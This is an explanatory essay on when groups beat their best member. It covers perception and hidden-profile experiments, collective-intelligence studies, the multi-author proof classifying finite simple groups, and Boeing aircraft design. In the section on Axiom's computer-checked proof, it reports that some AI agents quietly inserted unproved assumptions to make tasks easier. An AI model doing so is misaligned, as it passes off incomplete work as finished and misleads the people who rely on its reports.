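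Demonstrability depends on the people as well as the problem. In the University of Kansas's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), an account of research on workplace teams, the management researcher Nate Meikle points out that an employee may want the right answer but want to please the boss more. A team with members like this can fail even when the problem has a clear solution, as the bomber crews that ignored their gunners did.

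Groups also benefit from starting with their best member's work and trying to improve it. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) tried several ways of getting groups to reach decisions. The groups most likely to outdo their best member were those prompted by an analogy to identify that member and build on that person's work.

### Two people judging a faint image

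People make many judgements that they cannot support with an argument. A radiologist may feel fairly sure that a shadow is a tumour without being able to prove it to a colleague. Bahrami and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which people could share only an impression and how sure they were of it.

Two people watched a screen that showed two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six striped patches, and in one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately said which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The experimenters measured sensitivity, written s, by how sharply a person's answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. A more sensitive person could detect a fainter difference.

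In the model that best fitted the results, the two people tell each other only how confident they are. Each person gets a noisy impression, x, of the difference between the displays. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the person's sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ and their confidence is x/σ. The pair adds the two confidences, counting them as positive for the second display and negative for the first, so when they disagree they choose the more confident person's answer.

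If the true difference is d, the two confidences add up on average to d/σ1 + d/σ2. Each one has a variance of 1, so the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing the average by the noise gives the sensitivity of the pair:

s_pair = (s1 + s2)/√2

Let person 1 be the more sensitive, and let r = s2/s1 be the partner's relative sensitivity. The pair's sensitivity divided by person 1's is (1 + r)/√2. The pair therefore beats person 1 only if r is greater than √2 − 1, which means the partner must be more than about 41 per cent as sensitive as person 1.

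If the partner is 80 per cent as sensitive as the better member, the pair is 1.8/√2, or about 1.27, times as sensitive as the better member. On images that the better member judges correctly 84 per cent of the time, the partner alone would be right 79 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent. If the partner is only 20 per cent as sensitive, the ratio is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. On the same images, the partner would be right 58 per cent of the time and the pair 80 per cent, so the better member would be more accurate alone.

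A weak partner harms the pair's performance because the pair cannot tell a confident good judgement from a confident bad one. If they could also share how noisy their impressions were, they could give the weaker person less weight. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(s1² + s2²), which is never below that of the better member. The brain seems to weight signals in a similar way when it combines sight and touch, but people in conversation apparently do not.

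In the first experiment, the 15 pairs were fairly evenly matched and did significantly better than their better members. In the second, the experimenters made the pairs unequal by secretly adding visual noise to one person's screen on some trials. When the weaker member's sensitivity fell below about 40 per cent of the stronger one's, most pairs did worse than the stronger member alone. Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who talked but never learned the right answer still did better than their better member, while pairs who could see each other's choices but not discuss them did no better, even though they learned the right answer after every trial.

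The second experiment made deference almost impossible because the noise switched between the two people at random and neither knew about it. A patient who sees a doctor and a neighbour disagree has far more evidence about whom to trust. The result applies best to cases where people differ widely in skill and have no track record showing who is better. The delegation argument also has problems in those cases.

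### What only one member knows

A group whose members are equally able and equally honest can also fail if each has a different part of the information. Garold Stasser and William Titus designed an experiment to test this in 1985. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified version, in which three people choose between two candidates for a job. Four points favour candidate A and three favour candidate B, so A is the better choice. But each person is told all three points for B and only two for A, one that everybody has and one that nobody else has, so everyone arrives preferring B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the better choice appears only when people combine what they know.

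In a hidden profile task, information is divided among the members of a group so that none of them can find the right answer alone. This gives the group an excellent chance to beat its best member, but most groups fail to do so. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) found that 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but far fewer did when the information was divided. The groups with divided information spent most of the discussion on facts that everybody already had and on facts that supported their members' initial preferences.

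Some of this happens even if nobody is biased. Suppose each person mentions any given fact with probability 0.4. A fact known to only one person comes up 40 per cent of the time, but a fact known to all three comes up 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³), because any of them can raise it. On average the discussion will bring out 2.4 points for B and 2.0 for A, so B still looks better. For A to come out ahead on average, each person would have to mention more than about 63 per cent of what they know.

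*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists information overload and biased memory as other causes that make things worse. Biased memory means that people more easily remember facts that favour the option they already prefer. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all of it. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or by computer.

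Whether a group believes the answer can be proved also matters. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then met to discuss it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they could only judge who was the most likely suspect. Both sets of groups had the same evidence, but when the crucial clues were divided among the members, the groups that expected a solution were more likely to name the murderer. A group that believes the answer can be proved has a reason to keep looking for missing clues instead of stopping as soon as its members agree on a reasonable opinion.

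Hidden profiles are artificial tasks that experimenters design so that groups with poor habits will fail. In ordinary life, the facts that everyone knows often point to the right choice, and discussing only those facts does no harm. The experiments show that groups are bad at finding the cases where shared facts point to the wrong choice, but they don't measure how common those cases are.

### Simple and complex versions of one task

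Tasks involving codes, faint images and job candidates differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference decides whether a group beats its best member. Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by varying the complexity of a single task. Their 1,200 participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible while obeying rules about who could live near whom. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex, because moving one student could force several others to move. After all the participants had worked alone, the researchers randomly assigned them to work in groups or continue alone.

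The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...* reports that the best individuals were more efficient than groups on simple versions of a problem, but groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on complex versions. Groups lost a roughly constant amount of time to coordination on easy problems, where they had little to gain from working together. On hard problems, they produced more solutions, worked faster, and tried a wider range of solutions.

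The groups' solutions were better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals, so anyone who wanted the best possible assignment, and did not mind waiting, should still have asked the top scorer. MIT Sloan, the business school where Almaatouq works, accordingly advises managers to use a group when they need a workable answer to a complex problem quickly, and people working independently when the problem is simple. A group can also finish sooner yet use more labour, since three people who take half as long as one person work 50 per cent more hours in total.

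### Is there a general group ability?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single number called general intelligence. If groups have something similar, a group that is good at puzzles should also tend to be good at negotiating and brainstorming. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested this with 699 people in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. Forty groups of three worked on a range of tasks for up to five hours, and another 152 groups of two to five took part in a second study.

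The researchers found such a factor and called it c. Surprisingly, it was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when members shared speaking turns more equally, when more of them were women, and when they were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. This suggested that a manager could build an intelligent team without hiring especially intelligent people.

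Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found nearly the opposite. In the three studies in *Smart groups of smart people*, with 312 people, individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The number of women and equal turn-taking did not predict performance. If they are right, a group's intelligence depends mostly on the intelligence of its members.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from Woolley's team and others and argued that the evidence did not support a single general factor in group ability. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that a team's performance depends on several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skill. LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?* describes another study that cast doubt on the factor,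 in groups that worked online.

Woolley and others replied to Credé and Howardson in 2018. A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the way a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' individual skill in predicting its score. The analysis had far more data than Bates and Gupta did, though Woolley and Thomas Malone, who both worked on the original paper, also took part in it. It does not show that good teamwork causes the whole difference, because able people may find it easier to work well together.

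In the latest analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) went back to the same 22 studies and found that a model with three abilities (collective memory, attention and reasoning) under a general factor fitted the results well. This partly supports Credé, because it means a single score misses part of what makes groups differ. But the analysis uses the same groups as the 2021 one, so it isn't a fresh test of whether the general factor exists.

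None of these studies settles whether groups beat their best members. The factor only ranks groups against other groups, so the highest-ranked group might still do worse than its best member would alone.

### From five people to eight billion

In most of these experiments the participants had similar educations and no time to prepare, so the results isolate what people gain or lose by working together. They also show that groups sometimes fail even without politics, money or bureaucracy, since three strangers with nothing at stake will overlook a fact that only one of them knows.

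But the best member of a small group is usually not exceptional. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of five people is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of eight billion would be more than six above it. Laughlin's groups beat students who were only somewhat better than typical, so their success is no reason to expect a committee to beat the world's best mathematician.

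Adding more people can also reverse a result found in pairs. Extending Bahrami's formula to n people gives a group sensitivity equal to the sum of their sensitivities divided by √n. By this formula, an expert paired with someone a fifth as sensitive does worse than the expert alone. With fifteen such partners the group matches the expert, and with a hundred it is about twice as sensitive. Nobody has tested this in Bahrami's experiments, and it would work only if people's errors were independent, which the chess voters' errors clearly were not.

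Wiley and Jensen's sessions were also short, generally under an hour, which left members too little time to learn whose judgement to trust, train one another or invent a better way to divide the work. Companies and scientific fields have years to do these things, though they can also develop rivalries and bad habits in that time.

The largest difference between these groups and humanity is in their tasks. Any student in Laughlin's experiment could have learned everything needed to crack the code, and some working alone did. Many of humanity's achievements depend on more knowledge than one person can acquire in a lifetime, and a short laboratory experiment cannot reproduce that condition.

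## Breadth of knowledge: a mathematical proof too long for one person

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem whose proof no single person has read in full. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. It fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), which describes how the company used AI agents to check the proof by computer.

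In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations in which each can be undone, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single transformation in the collection. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations. These rotations form a group. Larger groups break down into smaller ones, much as 60 breaks down into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, and groups that break down no further are called simple.

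The theorem lists every finite simple group. Some consist of the rotations of a polygon with a prime number of sides. Others consist of half the possible ways to shuffle five or more objects. Sixteen more infinite families, the groups of Lie type, come from grids of numbers. The remaining 26 groups are called "sporadic". The largest of them, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

Finding the 26 sporadic groups took great skill, but proving that there were no others took most of the pages.

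### How a hundred people divided the work

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that every finite simple group, except the groups of polygon rotations, has an even number of elements. A group with an even number of elements must contain a transformation that cancels itself when done twice. Mathematicians could study the part of the group around that transformation and try to work out the whole group.

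For years mathematicians chose their own problems. Then, in Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan for the whole proof. The proof would assume that the list was incomplete and consider the smallest simple group missing from it. Any simple group inside that group would be smaller, and so already on the list. Gorenstein sorted the possible forms of the missing group into cases. If every case led back to a group on the list, no group could be missing.

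This divided the proof into cases, so a young mathematician could work on one without mastering the others. *Big mathematics* reports that colleagues in 1972 thought the plan good but completely unrealistic. Four years later one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote to Feit that the ball game was over.

Gorenstein had no formal authority over anyone. He tracked progress, steered people towards open cases and kept them enthusiastic, much as Irina Krush did for the World team against Kasparov. Coordination was also cheap. The US Air Force paid $133,500 for a year of group theory at Princeton in 1968–69, and Alperin guessed that the entire effort had cost a few million dollars. The effort still had process losses, including duplicated work and false starts. Soviet mathematicians published many relevant papers, but Remmert and Waldecker found hardly any sign that mathematicians on either side of the Iron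 Curtain used the other side's results.

Thompson was one of the ablest people involved, and his main series of papers on the problem ran to 410 pages and appeared over seven years. At that pace, he would have needed about 250 years to write 15,000 pages. A lone author might have found a shorter proof, but would also have had to invent every technique that the others supplied.

### The missing case

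Gorenstein probably understood the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups better than anyone, but he did not know how long it was. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) told an international congress that the proof would cover at least 5,000 pages, perhaps 80 per cent of which already existed. The estimate was 5,000 to 10,000 pages by 1980 and 10,000 to 15,000 by 1994.

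It was also unclear when the work was finished. In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher dated the proof's completion to the summer of 1980, with at least another thousand pages still to be published. Gorenstein first chose August 1980, then February 1981.

A large piece of the proof was missing. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* divides the proof into four cases, according to whether the groups are small or large and odd or even. The missing piece was the case of the small even groups, called quasithin, which behave roughly like small grids of numbers drawn from a number system with an even number of elements. A mathematician had worked on this case but left the work incomplete and unpublished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

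For 23 years, then, mathematicians relied heavily on a theorem that nobody had proved. In a 2004 review, quoted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that almost all the major problems open in finite group theory before 1980 had been solved. If the quasithin case had contained a new group, mathematicians would have had to recheck many of those solutions.

### Knowing something that nobody has checked

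A written proof is a conjunctive task, because one bad step can invalidate it. If each of 500 articles independently had a 99 per cent chance of being free of serious error, the chance that all of them were sound would be 0.7 per cent.

The group theorists knew that their articles contained mistakes. Some results were so complicated that even the experts who reviewed them did not follow every step. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* quotes Paul Fong's review of a 260-page paper, where Fong admitted he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, who had a reputation for small errors. Drawing on the historian Alma Steingart, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe how personal trust and reputation came to influence which results people accepted.

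The experts defended the proof by arguing that any mistakes would be "local", meaning that someone could repair them without changing the list of groups. Gorenstein added that so many people had approached the problem in different ways that they could not all have missed a group.

This again assumes independence, which was only partly true here. The main contributors went to the same conferences, exchanged unpublished papers and trained one another's students, and outsiders found it hard to contribute. Thompson was less confident than Gorenstein about finding anything they had missed. When a colleague asked him to imagine St Peter refusing him entry to heaven until he had found one overlooked group, Thompson said he would have no chance.

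Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that a theorem is correct from knowing it by having worked through the proof. A physicist can know that the classification is correct by trusting group theorists, just as most people know the distance to the Sun by trusting astronomers. Each group theorist also had to trust the others for most of the proof, because none of them had worked through all of it.

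It still seems reasonable to say the community knew the theorem, at least once the quasithin gap was closed. For most steps, somebody could have explained the argument and repaired it if it failed. But that kind of knowledge depends on living people remembering it. Much of it was tacit, passed on in conversation rather than in print, and by 2015 the experts were worried that, as Smith put it, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

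Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun writing a second proof in 1982 to deal with this. They wanted it in one place, with clearly stated background results and no references to unpublished work. They expected it to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages. Someone checking five pages every working day would need about three years for 4,000 pages, compared with twelve years for the original 15,000.

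Gorenstein died in 1992. In 2018 Solomon expected the series to reach twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023, more than forty years after work began. Even when finished, the new proof would rely on Aschbacher and Smith's work for the quasithin case. Four of the experts also wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared to a student crib. It shows how the parts of the proof fit together but is not a substitute for them.

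### The computer-checked proof

On 26 October 2026 Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents translated the original proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. They could build on earlier work such as *FormaTheoria* (2026), which had already covered several of the theorems used in the classification, including Feit and Thompson's.

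Like Gorenstein, Axiom needed a plan that split the work. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that the staff began with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Some agents made a task easier by quietly adding an unproved assumption, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. On 13 October, the dozens of agents completed only one milestone task because the remaining problems were too large, so the staff broke them into smaller pieces.

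The agents found many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables or conditions that an author forgot to state. But Axiom considered 34 departures from the published record serious enough to call noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

One error was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on the quasithin case. They had stated that two quantities were always equal, but the agents found a group for which one was 1 and the other was 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the statement, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to rework that argument too.

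The most serious error was in Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which helps to identify a simple group from part of its internal structure. Walter had assumed that applying a certain operation to groups in a particular family would always produce groups in the same family, but the agents found a counterexample. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was flawed. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and an idea Solomon had published in 1976 helped the agents construct a new argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter repair using methods from the original proof.

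The mathematicians together therefore got the list right but some of the reasoning wrong. As Feit had predicted in 1983, the errors could be repaired and did not lead to new simple groups. The experts' trust in one another was a good guide to whether the theorem was true, but it helped little in finding the mistakes. One mistake survived for 40 years in the work of an author whom colleagues already knew to be error-prone.

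The repair also shows that the worry about ageing was justified. Lyons and Solomon were still available to consult, but a team that found the same gap in 2060 might have had only the papers.

Lean greatly reduces what a person has to take on trust. The computer checks the reasoning, so a reader mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says the crucial definitions behind that statement run to about 5,600 lines, which one patient specialist could read. It also argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded. If a programmer had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. A successful proof would not rule out an unwanted extra entry, since the theorem requires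 only that every simple group appear on the list.

### The burden of knowledge

Few theorems need a 15,000-page proof like this one, but many fields contain more than one person can master. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers must either study longer before they can add to it or learn a narrower part of it. Specialists then need partners who know the rest.

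In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones looked for these effects among inventors with US patents. Their age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 per cent per decade, which would double team size in 44 years. Inventors also became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

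Jones's explanation accounts for all three trends, though each could have another cause. For example, cheap phone calls and email make teamwork easier, and people may stay in education longer because employers demand more qualifications. Jones also found that teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent drew on a larger body of earlier work, as his theory predicts.

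Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi found the same move towards teams in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), which covered 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratories, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

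Team papers were also cited more, and their lead grew. In science and engineering they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. The advantage shrank only slightly when the researchers excluded self-citations.

These figures compare team papers with solo papers by other people, so they do not show what a team's best member would have achieved alone. Strong researchers may attract more collaborators, and teams may get more funding. Citations also partly measure attention, and five authors can tell more colleagues about a paper than one can. Jones's evidence is more direct on whether individuals are falling behind, because it shows each person working in a narrower area despite spending longer preparing.

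### Polymath: an open invitation to prove a theorem

The classification had a tight inner circle that outsiders struggled to enter. In January 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers started an open project called Polymath. He proposed a problem on his blog and invited anyone to help solve it in the comments, even with half-formed ideas.

The problem concerned a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The density Hales–Jewett theorem states, roughly, that if the board has enough dimensions, nobody can fill even a small fixed fraction of its squares without completing a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another area of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

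After 37 days Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded, and it had. According to Gowers and Michael Nielsen, 27 people had contributed about 800 mathematical comments, totalling about 170,000 words. But most of the work came from far fewer people. Gowers had hoped for dozens of serious contributors and wrote afterwards that the number had settled at a handful, all of whom he already knew. He and Terence Tao, another of the most active participants, had each won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

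Polymath was certainly fast. Gowers compared it to driving a car after years of pushing one. It is less clear that the group did anything its strongest members could not have done alone, since neither Gowers nor Tao spent those weeks on the same problem by himself. Two people had already proved the theorem without a large group. Unlike the classification, the finished proof was short enough for one mathematician to understand completely, so it did not take a group to hold all the knowledge involved.

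A later Polymath project gives a better comparison. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. Polymath participants divided up his argument, improved each part and brought the figure down to 4,680. Then James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, found a different method on his own and reached 600. Tao independently found much the same method at about the same time. Maynard joined the next stage of the project, and the group combined his idea with its earlier work to bring the figure down to 246.

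## Engineering: how thousands of people design an airliner

The parts of an airliner have to agree on paper, like the parts of a proof, but they also have to fit into the same space, share electrical power and keep working together for decades. Boeing's 777, a long-range jet that entered service in 1995, shows how a company can organise thousands of people to design something that none of them fully understands.

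In *The Boeing 777* (1997), Wolf Glende, the programme's chief engineer for systems, puts the workforce at 4,500 engineers and 6,500 manufacturing staff, plus 200 suppliers. He wrote that no single person understood every aspect of such a job. The amount of work also rules out a single designer. If only half the engineers were working on an average day of the two-year design phase, together they put in 4,500 years of work.

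### Dividing the work

On earlier aircraft, Boeing's designers tended to finish a part and pass the drawings to the factory, where workers might find that the part was hard to make or overlapped with another. Such mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. For the 777, Boeing set up 238 design/build teams, each responsible for one area of the aircraft and led jointly by engineering and manufacturing. Other members came from purchasing, maintenance, quality control and finance, and often from suppliers and airlines. A mechanic could therefore object to the position of a pump before anyone built it.

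The teams could work separately because they agreed on interfaces. An interface describes how two parts connect, with details such as the position of bolt holes, the voltage of a supply or the format of a signal. The makers of an altimeter, for example, need to know how to send a height reading to the flight computers, but not what the computers will do with it.

All the teams worked from one digital model. Engineers drew parts in three dimensions on about 2,200 workstations, and software combined the parts into a virtual aircraft and showed where any overlapped. A separate organisation ran formal reviews of each region of the aircraft. On a typical 777, only four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines did not fit and needed rework, compared with hundreds on an aircraft designed without a digital model. The case study *Boeing 777* reports that requests for engineering changes fell from 6,000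 to 600.

Glende was praising his own programme, but he also listed its problems. Digital drawings took engineers about 60 per cent more effort than paper ones. Some engineers spent many hours refining an installation and then had to start again because requirements or interface data arrived late. People also needed training and constant encouragement not to slip back into working alone.

### Near-decomposability

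In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) explained why this kind of division works. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch as a single piece, so an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When Hora answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

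Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. The probability that Tempus finishes a whole watch without a call is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. The probability that Hora finishes a unit without one is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000, which would still put Tempus out of business.

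In engineering, the interruption is a design change. If every part of an aircraft depended closely on every other part, changing one would force everyone to start over.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups, and weakly but not negligibly between groups. His example was a building with perfect outside insulation, thick walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will even out within hours, but differences between rooms will take days to disappear. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's behaviour.

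In the same way, the engineers who design an aircraft's generators need to know how much power the galley will draw, but not how its ovens work. Simon pointed out that departments in an organisation act like walls in a building, because people deal mostly with their own department. This saves much communication. A group of 4,500 engineers has about 10 million possible pairs. Dividing them into 238 equal teams leaves only about 41,000 pairs within teams, and one link between every two teams adds another 28,000.

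But there is no perfect way to divide an aircraft among teams. Each 777 team handled one type of system, so engineers also studied some functions across the whole aircraft. For stall warning, they checked that every system involved would do its part, both normally and after failures. Later Boeing programmes instead gave each team a region of the aircraft, which Glende said made it easier to fit parts together but harder to manage functions that crossed several regions.

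The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the further problem that causes and effects are not always proportional. Two parts may hardly affect each other in normal flight, but one may overwhelm the other after a rare failure. Engineers who have studied only normal flight may leave the two parts to teams that seldom talk.

### The 777's flight controls, from requirement to flight test

The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner: the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers instead of pulling on cables. According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a central requirement was that the aircraft feel familiar to pilots. Boeing kept the usual column, wheel and pedals, and designed the computers to discourage dangerous commands without blocking them. If a pilot banks too steeply, the wheel becomes harder to turn, but the pilot can override this resistance by pushing harder.

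The controls also had to survive failures. Boeing used three flight computers, each with three processors, so nine processors perform the same calculations. If one stops, the rest carry on. A processor or sensor that keeps running but gives wrong answers is more dangerous, so the system compares several sources. For height above the ground, it takes the middle of three altimeter readings, so one wildly wrong reading does no harm. This is a kind of majority vote, and like Condorcet's juries it relies on independent errors. If each altimeter gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will do so on about three flights in a million.

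In the summer of 1992, before full-scale development of the system, Boeing tested the control software on a modified 757. The first officer's controls ran the new software, while the captain's stayed connected to the ordinary mechanical system. Pilots from Boeing, airlines and regulators flew it.

*777 flight controls validation process* (Buus, McLees and colleagues, 1997) describes the formal checks. Engineers had to show that the requirements were correct and complete, and that the finished system and aircraft met them. Test pilots then used a laboratory with real generators, wiring and flight-deck equipment to rehearse each test as if it were a flight.

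The 777 first flew in June 1994, and test flights still revealed new problems. Aviation Week's *Boeing Corrects Several 777 PIOs* reports several cases of pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them worse. Boeing fixed these by changing software and hardware. It also learned from them, or at least from the wider attention to the problem at the time. According to Lee's *Recent Experience in Flight Testing for Pilot Induced Oscillations* (2000), Boeing has used a standard set of manoeuvres to look for such oscillations since the 777-200, the first version of the aircraft.

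Another lesson from the same flight tests was lost. A presentation by Boeing (2006) describes a test event from 1994–95 that some staff knew about but nobody recorded for later programmes. The company's system for sharing such lessons was informal and did not guarantee that critical information would reach the next team.

### How MCAS gained authority

In 2011 Airbus was preparing a more fuel-efficient rival to the Boeing 737, whose design dated from the 1960s. Boeing decided to fit the 737 with larger engines instead of designing a new aircraft, and called the result the 737 MAX. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

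The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The staff chose which emails to quote after two crashes, when they knew which ones mattered, so the warnings stand out more than they would have at the time.

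The original MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) were unusually high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors are on the outside of the aircraft near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can damage them.

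Boeing had already built a safer version for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the control column.

After the changes to the MAX, a false reading that could once have moved the stabiliser slightly could push the aircraft into a dive. Regulators relied on certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators whose findings the committee quotes, found Boeing had not updated to describe these changes.

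On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

### Who knew what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets some Boeing employees, whom it calls authorised representatives, carry out certification work on its behalf. The table below, which draws on the committee's findings, includes these representatives and Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer.

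| Fact | People who knew | People who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Some engineers and test pilots, and at least four authorised representatives | Teal, the head of the MAX programme, and apparently the FAA and airline pilots |
| MCAS relied on one sensor at a time | Engineers working on MCAS | Teal |
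| MCAS could activate repeatedly | Engineers and test pilots who discussed it in 2016 | Teal |
| Boeing had expanded MCAS in March 2016 | Teal and the head of the programme, who approved it | The FAA official who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
| MCAS existed | Boeing, the FAA and at least one airline | Most MAX pilots |

The 2012 result could have changed the design. Boeing had not rated an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. The FAA advises that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had assumed some pilots would need ten seconds, it would have had to rate the failure as catastrophic, and one sensor would not have been enough.

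Boeing's engineers shared the result with one another. In 2012 an engineer asked whether to raise the rating because some pilots might react too slowly, and six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the finding. But those documents called a four-second reaction "typical". In the email the committee quotes, only two pilots took the test, and one needed more than ten seconds to react.

### Ignorance or incentives?

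One explanation is that nobody combined the facts, as in the hidden-profile experiments. The international panel found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, to groups that were not in contact. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's leaders approved the expansion of MCAS at about 8 a.m. At 11.16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the expansion.

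The other explanation is that people knew enough, but the company had reasons not to act. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. Staff at a 2013 meeting worried that presenting MCAS as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also adjusted the stabiliser. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures and a culture of concealment among the main factors the committee identified.

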